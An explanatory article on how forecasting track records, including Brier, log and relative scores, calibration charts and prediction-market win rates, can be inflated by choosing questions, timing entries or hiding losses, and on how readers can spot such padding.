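# Gaming forecasting track records through selective choice of questions

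## How forecasts are scored and why the choice of questions matters

A forecasting track record is the published summary of how a person's past predictions turned out, usually an average or a sum of scores. Public forecasting platforms such as Good Judgment Open and Metaculus keep these records for anyone who signs up. They post questions with a deadline and a checkable answer, for instance whether a government will fall before the end of the year. Forecasters state a probability, which they may revise, and the platform scores their forecasts once the answer is known. Forecasters mostly choose which questions to answer. Gaming a track record through question selection means using that freedom to improve the record without forecasting any better.

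### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who is certain scores 0 if right and 1 if wrong, and one who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

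Brier (1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. He wanted to stop forecasters from "playing the system" by working out which forecast would earn the best mark instead of what the weather would do. His version adds the squared gap for rain to the squared gap for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. Good Judgment Open still uses that scale for yes/no questions, but the figures here use the 0 to 1 scale.

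The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. A forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not. Metaculus uses the log score, and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score (*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, 2025).

The log score and the Brier score differ most near certainty. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 in log score if right and loses 2.3 if wrong. The same move worsens the Brier score by less than 0.02 if wrong. Metaculus prefers the log score because it is more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, and the platform wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened would score minus infinity, so the platform accepts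 only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions.

### Why a proper rule makes honesty pay

Both scores are proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster who has to answer a question gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines this formally. Here S(P, Q) is the expected score of someone who states P when her belief is Q, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

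Suppose a forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening. The table shows the score she should expect from each of four possible forecasts. The last column uses a rule that Metaculus offers as a cautionary example, in which the score is the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected score under the simple rule (higher is better) |
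|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.17 | −0.526 | 0.62 |
| 80% | 0.16 | −0.500 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.17 | −0.545 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 0.20 | minus infinity | 0.80 |

Under the Brier and log scores, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The simple rule is improper because anyone who thinks an event is more likely than not can expect to score best by claiming to be certain it will happen.

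A little algebra shows where the Brier figures come from. If the true probability is q and the forecaster states p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the penalty for misjudging or misreporting the probability, and it is zero when the forecaster states q. The term q(1 − q) depends only on the question, so even a forecaster who knows the true probability exactly has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q). Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show this in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* before proving theorems about which questions a score-seeking forecaster should skip.

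Properness concerns how different answers to the same question score, not whether a forecaster should answer that question, skip it or find an easier one. She can reduce (p − q)² only by forecasting well and honestly, but she can reduce q(1 − q) just by choosing questions whose answers are nearly certain.

### Two forecasters with equal skill

Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Boris, both know every true probability. Ana answers twenty questions about events that each have a 5% chance. She says 5% every time, and her expected Brier score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Boris answers twenty questions about events that each have a 40% chance. He says 40% every time, and his expected score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Neither could expect to do better on the questions they took, yet Boris's expected score is about five times as bad as Ana's. The log score also favors Ana, who expects about −0.20 per question,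 while Boris expects about −0.67.

Luck will rarely close a gap of this size. Boris's best possible average is 0.16, which he gets if none of his twenty events happens. Ana does worse than that only if four or more of her events happen, which has a chance of about 1.6% if the events are independent. A longer record makes the comparison more misleading, because Ana's average settles closer to 0.0475 and Boris's to 0.24.

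A bad forecaster can also beat Boris by answering Ana's questions. Someone who said 45% to each would be badly wrong about all of them, but would still expect a score of 0.16 + 0.0475 = 0.2075. The same effect occurs in weather forecasting even when nobody is gaming the score. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecasts scored 0.095 on the 0 to 1 scale, while saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21. In a town where it rains one day in twenty, a forecaster who cannot tell which days are more likely to be wet can say 5% every morning and expect 0.0475, half the score of the skilled forecaster in Brier's example.

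Gneiting and Raftery call scores directly comparable only when they refer to "exactly the same set of situations". Otherwise, they warn, differences in how predictable the events were get mixed up with differences in forecasting skill. They give the example of weather, which is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others.

Two other measures come up often in discussions of track records. The first, calibration, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance, about 70% occur. Calibration does not distinguish Ana from Boris, since both are perfectly calibrated, and the forecaster who says 5% every morning in the dry town is calibrated too.

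A relative score is the forecaster's score on a question minus the score of the crowd, or of the other forecasters, on the same question. Metaculus's version, the Peer score, is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and everyone else's, times 100. Subtraction fixes the crudest form of the problem. With Brier scores, q(1 − q) is part of both the forecaster's and the crowd's expected scores, so it cancels, leaving the difference between their errors. But the crowd's error varies by question, so forecasters can still raise a relative score by picking questions on which other people do badly. If the crowd says 10% on Ana's questions when the true probability is 5%, she beats it by 0.0025 per question on average. If it says 60% on Boris's when the true probability is 40%, he beats it by 0.04. Boris now looks far better than Ana, although they are still equally good.

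### What people use track records for

These records matter because people use them to decide whom to believe, and there is evidence that they are right to try. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021), a study of how to identify skilled forecasters in a geopolitical tournament, reviews research reporting that forecasters with a record of high accuracy tend to keep it. If skill lasts and the scores measure it, past scores help predict future ones.

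Lewis (2023), in *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, describes two everyday uses for a forecasting track record. Someone who gives advice can report their accuracy so that the listener knows how much weight to give the advice. When two camps disagree in public, an onlooker can ask which has forecast better in the past instead of relying on whose argument sounds more convincing. Lewis considers the usual substitutes poor, because people remember their successes better than their failures, and neither social status nor subject expertise is an accurate guide to forecasting ability.

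Jobs and money also depend on the records. Sempere and Lawsen report that Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, draws its Superforecasters from the top 2% of forecasters on that site, and they count this as a further distortion of incentives. In Metaculus tournaments, a forecaster's share of the prize pool is proportional to the square of their summed Peer scores, if that sum is positive.

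Yet the most prominent number on a forecaster's profile can be almost impossible to interpret. Lewis, who forecasts on Good Judgment Open, says that a Brier score of 0.3 there (0.15 on the scale used here) may be good or bad depending on how hard the questions were. He thinks about the only safe inference is that a forecaster who scores worse than a coin flip is not doing well.

### The proposal to score researchers

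The same tools have a possible use outside forecasting platforms. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, have to decide which projects are worth months of work. They often rely on what they call research taste. *Research Taste*, by Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson, defines it as the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry. It combines knowledge that a researcher can explain to a colleague with feelings about which ideas are promising and which are dead ends, and researchers often cannot say where those feelings come from. Taste is also slow to test, because a researcher may wait months or years to learn whether a project was a good choice, even if an experiment gives a result within hours or days.

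An outsider therefore has little evidence for judging a researcher's claim to good taste, and asking other researchers helps less than one might hope. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well AI models judge pairs of AI safety research proposals, using the preferences of experienced researchers as the answer key. They estimate human agreement at 77% on the 92 pairs they kept; the AI model Fable 5 reached 60%. The 77% overstates how often researchers would normally agree, because these researchers first discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the test then kept only judgments they held with strong confidence. A reply in the comments on *TASTE* at LessWrong, a discussion forum, confirms that the researchers agreed no better than chance before the discussion. Even high agreement would not show that their judgments were accurate, since experts can share a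 mistake.

Scoring a researcher's predictions would provide a check that does not depend on colleagues' opinions. Before running an experiment, the researcher writes down a probability for each possible result. Afterwards, someone applies the Brier or log score, and over many experiments the researcher builds a track record. Researchers whose intuitions rest on a real understanding of AI systems should score better than those without it. Experienced researchers already recommend a private version of this to newcomers, to help them learn from failed projects.

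In the social sciences, *Predict science to improve science* (2019) proposes systematically collecting predictions before studies are run. One benefit is that a record of the experts' average prediction keeps people from dismissing a result afterwards as unsurprising. A study that finds no effect also becomes more informative if the experts had expected one. In *Forecasting research results*, Vivalt thinks such predictions are worth gathering as long as they are at least somewhat informative. She cites an experiment on how payment schemes affected effort in a ten-minute task, in which people's forecasts differed from the results but still correlated with them.

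A small exercise with alignment researchers suggests that writing down predictions can make overconfidence easy to see. *Optimistic assumptions longterm planning and cope* describes asking three junior researchers how likely their plan was to work, letting them try it, and repeating this until each had made three predictions. They said about 70% nearly every time, and all nine predictions were wrong. Only one of the three lowered his estimate, to 60%. A failed forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.49, about twice as bad as the 0.25 that anyone can get by saying 50%. Three people retrying a set exercise are weak evidence about alignment research, and the author thought that a later group with more experienced members did better.

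A record of predicted results would not measure taste directly. A researcher could foresee every result of a project that was not worth doing, or be right to pursue a question because nobody could guess the answer. The problem that Ana and Boris illustrate also applies here. Researchers choose their own projects, and therefore the questions they would make predictions about, so a scored researcher might come to prefer projects with foreseeable results.

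## Answering only the questions that help the score

The questions a forecaster should skip to improve her record depend on how the platform calculates it. An average Brier score rewards choosing easy questions, and a relative score rewards choosing questions that other people get wrong. Calibration and win rates don't adjust for difficulty, so she can improve them with predictions that take almost no knowledge.

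### Average scores and easy questions

Even a forecaster who knows an event's true probability, q, has an expected Brier score of q(1 − q), so uncertain questions can hurt her average. Sempere and Lawsen's first theorem concerns a forecaster whose average is a(1 − a), with a no higher than 50%. To improve that average, she should answer only questions where the true probability is below a or above 1 − a, because every question in between has a worse expected score than her current average.

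A forecaster with an average score of 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if she knows each probability exactly. Her expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 at either limit and higher in between. For example, if she forecasts 20% for an event with a 20% chance, four times out of five the event does not happen and she scores 0.04, which improves her average. The fifth time she scores 0.64. Her expected score is therefore 0.16, which is worse than her average.

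Under the second theorem, if her average is b², any forecast between b and 1 − b will worsen it whether or not the event happens. Her average is 0.09, so b is 0.3 and the range runs from 30% to 70%. A forecast of 40%, for example, scores 0.16 if the event does not happen and 0.36 if it does, both worse than 0.09. Both ranges widen as her average improves.

| Current average Brier score | True probabilities to skip | Forecasts that worsen the average whatever happens |
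|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 20% to 80% | 40% to 60% |
| 0.09 | 10% to 90% | 30% to 70% |
| 0.0475 | 5% to 95% | 22% to 78% |
| 0.0099 | 1% to 99% | 10% to 90% |

A forecaster who follows this advice has to become pickier over time. Suppose a platform resets everyone's average each January, and the true probabilities of its questions are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A perfectly informed forecaster who answers everything expects an average of 0.167 in the first year, which puts her cut-offs at 21% and 79%. If she answers only the questions outside those cut-offs in the second year, she expects 0.091, and the cut-offs move to about 10% and 90%. She expects 0.047 in the third year and 0.024 in the fourth, when she answers only one question in ten. Her average has improved sevenfold since the first year, although she knew every probability from the start.

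Differences in skill affect the score much less than the choice of questions does. Someone whose forecasts are all ten points off adds only 0.01 to his expected score on each question. If he answers only questions with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, his expected average is about 0.057, a third of what the perfectly informed forecaster gets by answering everything.

The average log score creates the same incentive. A perfectly informed forecaster with an average of −0.325 should also skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%. Any forecast between 28% and 72% will lower her average however the question resolves.

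Easy questions can hide overconfidence too. Someone who forecasts 100% for twenty independent events that each have a 99% chance of happening is overconfident, but still has an 82% chance of getting a perfect Brier score of 0.

People who write questions have even more freedom than people who answer them. *Can you cheat the Brier score?*, a blog post, discusses an interview in which Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, said the platform's forecasts had been on the right side of 50% for 77 of 81 questions, with an average Brier score of 0.072. The post imagines a rival platform that tries to beat this score by asking whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2020 instead of before 2030. The answer to the 2020 question is more certain, so equally skilled forecasters can expect a better score on it.

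The post's author saw no sign that Aguirre had manipulated the questions. But Aguirre's average Brier score alone could not have ruled it out, since anyone who forecasts 8% for events that each have an 8% chance of happening can expect an average of about 0.074.

Forecasters have limited time, which is a reasonable argument for being selective about questions. Sempere and Lawsen cite advice from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist best known for his research on superforecasters, to focus on questions where hard work is likely to improve the forecast. They object that people who use forecasts need answers to particular questions, and a forecaster's skill at finding easier ones doesn't help them. The two positions are compatible if a forecaster's choice of questions doesn't affect her score, but it does affect an average Brier score.

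The problem can also arise without deliberate cheating. Sempere and Lawsen warn that forecasters may treat a flawed score as feedback. A newcomer whose average gets worse with every close election and better with every near-certain question could easily conclude that she is bad at forecasting close elections.

### Relative scores and mistaken crowds

Relative scores take away most of the reward for answering easy questions, because the q(1 − q) term cancels and only the two squared errors remain. If the forecaster says p and the crowd says c, her expected gain over the crowd is

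(c − q)² − (p − q)².

If she knows the true probability and states it, p equals q and the gain is (p − c)². She gains nothing where the crowd is already right, however easy or hard the question is, and most where the crowd is furthest from the truth. (Platforms that subtract the crowd's score from the forecaster's show these gains as negative numbers.)

Suppose the crowd gives 5% to an event that certainly will not happen. A forecaster who knows this says 0% and gains 0.05² = 0.0025. If the crowd gives 30% to an event whose true probability is 10%, she gains 0.2² = 0.04, sixteen times as much. Sempere and Lawsen use the first case as an example but give the gain as 0.00125, having divided by two without explanation. The correct gain is 0.0025 on the 0 to 1 scale and 0.005 on Good Judgment Open's. Their point still holds, because all three numbers are tiny compared with what good forecasters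 achieve.

Their third theorem applies the logic of the first to relative scores. A forecaster who wants a good average relative score should answer only questions on which she expects to beat the crowd by more than her current average. They observe that good forecasters tend to average −0.05 or better. To gain 0.05 on a question, a perfectly informed forecaster needs the crowd to be at least 22 percentage points off. If the −0.05 refers to Good Judgment Open's doubled scale, 16 points are enough. In both cases, she should skip a question on which the crowd is off by ten points, leaving the error uncorrected. Adding up relative scores instead of averaging them removes this reason to skip, though sums create other incentives.

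The log score gives more weight to errors near certainty than the Brier score does. Suppose everyone else on Metaculus gives 5% to an event that cannot happen, and one forecaster enters the minimum of 0.1%. She earns a Peer score of about 5. If everyone else says 30% when the true probability is 10%, she can expect a Peer score of about 11.6 by saying 10%. The second question is worth only about 2.3 times as much as the first, compared with sixteen times under the Brier score.

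In the comments on an earlier forum version of the argument, which Sempere co-wrote, people disagreed about how much this matters. A developer at Cultivate Labs, which makes Good Judgment Open's software, defended relative scores. He argued that they encourage people to forecast where they can improve the crowd's forecast, which is exactly what a platform's operators want. He accepted that there were awkward cases but said that getting people to forecast at all was a much bigger problem.

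The reply gave the example of a question on whether China's Three Gorges Dam would fail before October 2020. If the crowd says 3% and the true probability is close to 0%, the difference matters to anyone living downstream. Yet correcting it gains only 0.0009 on the 0 to 1 scale, and a good forecaster who does so will make her average worse. Another objection was that people who correctly agree with the crowd get no credit, even though their forecasts make the crowd's estimate less vulnerable to later bad forecasts.

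For most questions, the developer has the stronger argument. A relative score at least encourages forecasters to work on questions where the crowd is badly wrong, while an average Brier score encourages them to work on questions people can already answer without help. Relative scores are least useful for rare disasters, where a small error in the probability can matter.

A forecaster also cannot improve a relative score just by disagreeing with the crowd. If she says 10% and the crowd says 30%, she gains 0.04 on average when the true probability is 10% and loses 0.04 on average when it is 30%. She gains on average only if the true probability is closer to her forecast than to the crowd's. One commenter under the forum post warned that crowds are usually good, so a forecaster who thinks the crowd is very wrong is usually mistaken herself.

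A less scrupulous forecaster could deliberately make the crowd's forecasts worse. Sempere and Lawsen describe one who opens many puppet accounts and uses them to enter bad forecasts on the questions she has answered. Her relative score improves because it is measured against the crowd's average. Honest forecasters on the same questions also benefit, so the trick works best on questions that few of her rivals have answered.

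### Padding a calibration record

Calibration is easier to improve than either kind of score. Suppose someone forecasts a 70% chance on each of twenty hard questions, and ten of the events happen. His forecasts are 20 points too high. He then gives a 1% chance to each of 180 unlikely events, and two happen. The gap between his forecasts and how often the events happened, averaged over all 200 forecasts, is now about 2 points, although he is no better at hard questions.

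A calibration chart reveals this trick if it shows each probability level separately. Only half of the events he put at 70% happened, and the chart still shows that, along with how few of them there were. But he can fix that part of the chart too, by picking thirteen events he knows are certain and giving them 70%. Now 23 of the 33 events at that level have happened, which is almost exactly 70%. The dishonesty shows in his Brier score, because each of the thirteen certain events scores 0.09 when it could have scored 0.

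Some sets of questions guarantee good calibration in advance. If ten teams are competing for one title and a forecaster gives each a 10% chance, exactly one of the ten will win. If he gives 50% to both "the bill will pass" and "the bill will not pass", exactly one will come true, so a record made up of such pairs is perfectly calibrated but contains no information.

A cruder measure is the share of questions on which a forecaster was on the right side of 50%. In the earlier example, Ana took events with a 5% chance, so she can expect to be on the right side 95% of the time. Boris knew just as much but took events with a 40% chance, so he can expect to be on the right side 60% of the time.

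Companies advertise this kind of figure. Polymarket, a large prediction market, said after the 2026 US midterm elections that 95% of its markets had correctly predicted the outcome, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* (2026). That may be impressive if many of the races were close, but if the favorite in every race had a 95% chance, anyone would have achieved it by naming the favorites.

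### Win rates on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. The price therefore works as a probability, because a contract at 60 cents is good value only if the event has more than a 60% chance. A trader's win rate is the share of her bets that paid off, and websites that track traders often display it prominently.

Anyone can have a high win rate by buying expensive contracts. Suppose a trader pays 97 cents each for contracts on events with a 95% chance of happening. She wins 95% of the time and loses an average of 2 cents per contract. Another trader pays 10 cents each for contracts on events with a 15% chance. He loses 85% of his bets but makes an average profit of 5 cents per contract, or half of what he staked.

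The obvious correction is to compare the win rate with the average price paid. *I rebuilt 0xinsider around Polymarket sports and esports* (2026), by the developer of a tool that tracks Polymarket accounts, gives the example of a trader who buys only at 85 cents and so wins about 85% of the time without any skill. The developer tested his own grading system by this standard on 67,531 bets of at least $10,000. Accounts with his top three grades won 1.57 percentage points more often than their prices implied, and accounts with his two lowest grades won 2.06 points less often. He has a product to promote, but he used the grade each account held before its bet was settled, so the result could not influence the grade.

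*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) turns the comparison into a statistical test for groups of traders. If prices are fair, a group that buys contracts at prices p₁, p₂, … should win p₁ + p₂ + … of them on average. If the bets are also independent, the variance of the number of wins is the sum of p(1 − p) over all the contracts. A group that wins about the expected number has paid fair prices, whatever its win rate.

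The same formula shows how long losses from buying expensive contracts can go unnoticed. A trader who makes 100 independent purchases at 97 cents should expect 97 wins if the prices are fair, with a standard deviation of 1.7. If she wins 95, she is only 1.2 standard deviations short, which could easily be bad luck. At that win rate, she would need about 290 purchases before the expected shortfall reached two standard deviations.

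Real buyers of expensive contracts have generally done better than the trader in this example. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025), in *Makers and Takers*, found that high-priced contracts on Kalshi, Polymarket's main rival, won more often than they needed to break even, while cheap ones won less often. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports the same pattern on Polymarket, where contracts at 30 cents or less lost money on average and those at 40 cents or more made money. Horse-race bettors also tend to overpay for outsiders. A trader who buys only favorites may therefore have a high win rate and make a small profit from this general bias without knowing anything about the events.

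One group of traders can pick the winning side more often than another and still make less money. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes a paper in which Joshua Della Vedova analyzed 222 million Polymarket trades. Ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time and lost money overall, while automated traders picked it 49.9% of the time and made $133 million. Someone who buys at 50 cents and is right gains 50 cents, but someone who buys the same contract at 85 cents gains only 15, and the ordinary traders tended to buy later. The automated group probably includes some busy humans, since Della Vedova counted any account with more than 1,000 trades as automated, as LeCompte (2026) notes in *Prediction Versus Execution*.

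The tracking service 0xInsider gives a more extreme example in its promotional material. One account was right 79.6% of the time but lost $42,254 overall, because its losses were much larger than its wins.

A high win rate is informative when the bets were made at low prices, because buying favorites cannot produce it. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) examined bets of $2,500 or more at 35 cents or less, which should win at most 35% of the time if the prices are fair. Overall, 14% of these bets won, but the rate was 52% for bets on military and defense events. The advocacy group treats that higher rate as a possible sign of inside information.

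### Losing bets that stay off the record

A win rate can also be wrong because some losses are missing. A winning contract on Polymarket pays $1 when its owner redeems it, so traders have a reason to close winning positions. A losing contract pays nothing, and closing it takes time and may incur a fee, so many traders leave losing positions open. If a tracking website calculates win rates from closed positions only, it leaves out those losses.

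Frank (2026), in *In-depth analysis of 27,000 trades by Polymarket's top ten whales*, looked for this effect among the ten accounts with the highest profits in December 2025. The most profitable, SeriouslySirius, had an apparent win rate of 73.7% over 4,690 settled positions, but it had left 1,791 losing positions open. Counting those as losses gives about 3,457 wins out of 6,481 positions, a true win rate of 53.3%. The same correction lowers the win rate of the second account, DrPufferfish, from 83.5% to 50.9%.

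Frank's article appeared in a cryptocurrency news outlet and was not peer reviewed, but its figures for SeriouslySirius are consistent with each other. 0xInsider, which uses its own method to count positions, lists a win rate of 50.3% over 6,339 markets for the account. Frank does not suggest that these traders were trying to deceive anyone. He cites saving time and fees as reasons for leaving losing positions open.

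The correction also changes which traders look accurate. The trader simonbanza, fourth by profit, had left only six losing positions open and had a true win rate of about 57.6%. DrPufferfish's win rate was far higher than that on closed positions, but its true win rate was lower. DrPufferfish still made about twice as much money as simonbanza that month, because its average win was more than eight times its average loss.

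Even a complete list of positions doesn't settle what counts as one prediction. DrPufferfish bet on 27 baseball teams to win the same championship, and together they had a better than even chance of including the champion. At most one of those bets could win, so the record would show at least 26 losses even if the champion was among them. Conversely, someone who bets against each of 30 teams is certain to win 29 bets, a win rate of 97%, without having an opinion about any team.

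Profit avoids some of these problems because it accounts for the price and size of each bet, but it is still an unreliable guide to forecasting skill. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) shows mathematically that a forecaster can be more accurate than the market without making money, and that simple strategies can make money without being more accurate. One large event can also determine whether thousands of people make money. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* points out that people who bought Trump contracts in 2024 made a profit even if they had paid too much.

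Researchers can allow for luck by comparing a trader's profits with what random betting would have produced. The Jerusalem Post describes a study that ran 10,000 random simulations of Polymarket accounts' trading. Only 12% of the biggest winners by profit beat the simulated benchmark. About 60% of the apparently lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events.

Tests of this kind do not remove the effect of choosing questions. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) examines a similar test by Gomez-Cram and colleagues and concludes that it measures lasting profitability only within the markets an account chose to enter. A trader who reacts quickly to injury news may be skilled at basketball markets, but that is no reason to trust her forecasts about wars or elections.

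Akey, Grégoire and colleagues analyzed 588 million Polymarket trades and found that traders who had a good month were somewhat more likely to have another the next month, but they say this may reflect which traders remain in the sample instead of skill. InGame, a gambling news site, goes further and concludes from the same research that the winners were not just lucky. It reports that the top 2% of traders bought contracts that ended up worth 8 to 15 cents more than they paid. This price comparison shows that these traders did more than buy favorites, but it can't rule out luck if the same bets were used to pick out the top 2%.

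### Publishing only the successes

Pundits and tipsters who publish predictions outside a forecasting platform have the most freedom, because they can decide what goes on the record after they know the result. Someone who makes twenty yes-or-no predictions by tossing a coin can expect to get ten right. If he deletes eight of the ten mistakes, his page shows ten successes out of twelve, or 83%. He does not need to delete anything if he mentions his successes often and his failures never.

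In an old scheme, a tipster builds a record that looks both perfect and honest to the customer. He writes to 1,024 people about a game between two evenly matched teams, telling half of them that one team will win and half that the other will. For the next game, he writes only to the 512 who received the correct tip, splits them in the same way, and repeats this after each game. After ten games, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row and may be willing to pay for the eleventh. A tipster can do the same on social media by opening many accounts, posting different predictions from each and promoting whichever account did best.

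This kind of selection can happen without a tipster. If 10,000 people each predict ten coin tosses, about ten of them will get every toss right. A website that ranks everyone and displays the top ten will show ten perfect records, and a journalist who interviews the leaders will hear them explain their methods. Each record is genuine and complete, but readers are misled because they do not see the other 9,990.

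Promoters sometimes advertise wins from bets that no one placed. Ars Technica's *Polymarket's viral videos showed people winning big, but the bets were fake* (June 2026) covered a Wall Street Journal investigation into videos of people apparently winning large bets. Polymarket had paid dozens of social media users to make simulated trades on copies of its website and to conceal the payment. According to FlowingData's *fake polymarket winnings* (2026), some of the winning bets would have lost if they had been real.

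Statistics cannot recover predictions that a forecaster never published or has since deleted. Readers need a dated list of predictions, made before the outcomes were known, from which the forecaster cannot remove anything. They also need to know whether the same person keeps other lists. Forecasting platforms and public trading records provide the dated list, but they do not prevent someone from opening a second account.

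### Signs of a padded record

The table lists, for each measure, the choice that improves it and the evidence a reader could check.

| Measure | Choice that improves it | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier or log score | Answer only questions with nearly certain answers | The crowd scores about as well on the same questions, and few forecasts fall between 10% and 90% |
| Average relative score | Answer only where the crowd seems badly wrong | The forecaster skipped most of the available questions |
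| Calibration | Add near-certain events, or sets of events whose total is known in advance | The number of forecasts at each probability, and Brier scores no better than the base rate would earn |
| Share of calls on the right side of 50% | Call foregone conclusions | The crowd was right about as often on the same questions |
| Win rate on a prediction market | Buy expensive contracts | The average price paid is as high as the win rate |
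| Win rate over closed positions | Leave losing contracts unredeemed | Open positions in markets that have already settled |
| Trading profit | Stake a large sum on one event | The profit disappears without that event, or on a separate set of events |
| Self-published predictions | Publish or keep only the successes | No complete, dated list from before the outcomes |

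## Timing entries and exits

Most platforms keep a question open for weeks or months and score the forecasts that stand on each day. A forecaster can therefore choose which days to be scored on as well as which questions to answer, and some days are much easier than others. A close election is hard to call months ahead but may be easy to call the night before the vote. She can improve her record by having a forecast in place only on the easy days, just as she can by answering only easy questions.

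### Entering late

According to GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, the site calculates a Brier score for every day on which a forecaster has a forecast standing, and her profile shows the average. Days before her first forecast don't count.

Suppose a question is open for 100 days and resolves No. The crowd's forecast is 40% for the first 90 days and 3% for the last 10. Someone who copies the crowd every day scores 0.4² = 0.16 on each of the first 90 days and 0.03² = 0.0009 on each of the last 10, which averages 0.144. Someone who starts copying the crowd on day 91 scores 0.0009. The latecomer's score is 160 times better, although both only copied the crowd.

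The latecomer takes a small risk. If the true probability is 3%, three such questions in a hundred will end in Yes, and he will score 0.94 on each. His expected score is 0.029, which is still very good. He also spends much less time on each question, but the average on his profile weights all questions equally. If he has ten questions at 0.144 and adds ten late entries at 0.0009, his average halves to about 0.072. A researcher who writes down a prediction after seeing pilot results has the same kind of advantage.

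GJ Open closes a question as of the day the event occurred, even if the news comes out later, and scores only forecasts made up to the day before. A forecaster therefore can't wait until the event has happened and then enter 99%. Late entry works best on questions that drift towards No, where the answer becomes nearly certain while the question is still open.

The profile also shows the median forecaster's Brier score for the same days beside the forecaster's own. The latecomer's 0.0009 would appear next to a median of 0.0009, so readers who compare the two can see that he did no better than the median forecaster.

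### The participation rate

Good Judgment Open ranks people by relative score, which gives late entry much less of an advantage. The site subtracts the median forecaster's average score from each forecaster's own and multiplies the difference by her participation rate, the share of possible days on which she had an active forecast. In the example, both the full-time copier and the latecomer get zero.

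Suppose a better forecaster says 20% for the first 90 days and then joins the crowd at 3%. She beats the crowd by 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12 on each of those 90 days, and her relative score is −0.108, where lower is better. If she makes the same forecasts but starts on day 46, she beats the crowd on only 45 days and gets half the credit, a relative score of −0.054.

*A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) shows that when a forecaster's average daily difference from the crowd is multiplied by her participation rate, the number of days she took part cancels. The result is the sum of her daily differences divided by the number of days the question was open. This is the same as giving her a zero for each day she missed, as if she had matched the crowd.

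When a score compares forecasters with the crowd and counts each missed day as zero, people who expect to beat the crowd have a reason to start early. People who expect to do worse have a reason to start late, since they avoid losing points on the days they miss.

### Leaving a question

GJ Open carries each forecast forward daily until the forecaster changes it, and she cannot delete it or withdraw from the question. The site says people would otherwise withdraw when a bad score became likely.

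Deleting a forecast from the record would help a cheat much more than withdrawing it for the remaining days. Suppose a forecaster says 10% for 60 days, then news arrives that makes the event 90% likely, and the event happens. If she could delete her forecasts, she would remove a score of 0.81 from her record. If she could only withdraw, her average would cover just those 60 days and stay at 0.81. Staying and saying 90% for the remaining 40 days would lower it to 0.49.

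In general, a forecaster cannot improve her expected profile score on a single question by withdrawing early. Whatever the news, her old forecasts cannot have a better expected score than an honest new one, so further days of honest forecasts never worsen her expected average. Withdrawing would help her relative score only if she expected to do worse than the crowd from then on.

A drawback of the ban is that a forecaster's record reflects how often she logs in as well as how well she forecasts. If she says 40% on the first day of the example and then forgets about the question, her forecast is still 40% on day 100, when everyone else is at 3%. Over the last ten days, she scores 0.159 a day worse than the crowd.

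Metaculus (2025) listed the option to withdraw from a question among the features it had added since mid-2024, for forecasters who no longer want to be "on the hook" for updates. A forecaster who withdraws scores zero from then on but keeps her earlier scores. In a worked example from Metaculus, a forecaster called Cedar predicts 20% on days two to five of a five-day question that resolves Yes, and gets a Peer score of −106. Had Cedar withdrawn after day three, the score would have been −50.

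By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the forecaster updates or confirms it. On a one-year question, this takes about five weeks. Users get an email reminder and can change the percentage. Metaculus announced updates to the feature in June 2025. Good Judgment Open has kept its ban, which still appeared in December 2025 in an FAQ dated August 2023.

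A forecaster can also raise her average by withdrawing early if a leaderboard divides her total by the time she was present, as the yearly Peer ranking on Metaculus does. Suppose she beats the others by 20 points a day for the first fifth of a question, and then they catch up. If she stays to the end, her average for the question is 4. If she leaves when the others catch up, it is 20, although she has contributed less. A minimum on total coverage limits how much she can gain this way from a handful of questions.

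### Questions that close early

Many questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline, so they can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the deadline. When a question on Good Judgment Open ends early, the site calculates the participation rate over the days it was open. Sempere and Lawsen proved that this makes the score improper, meaning it can reward dishonest forecasts.

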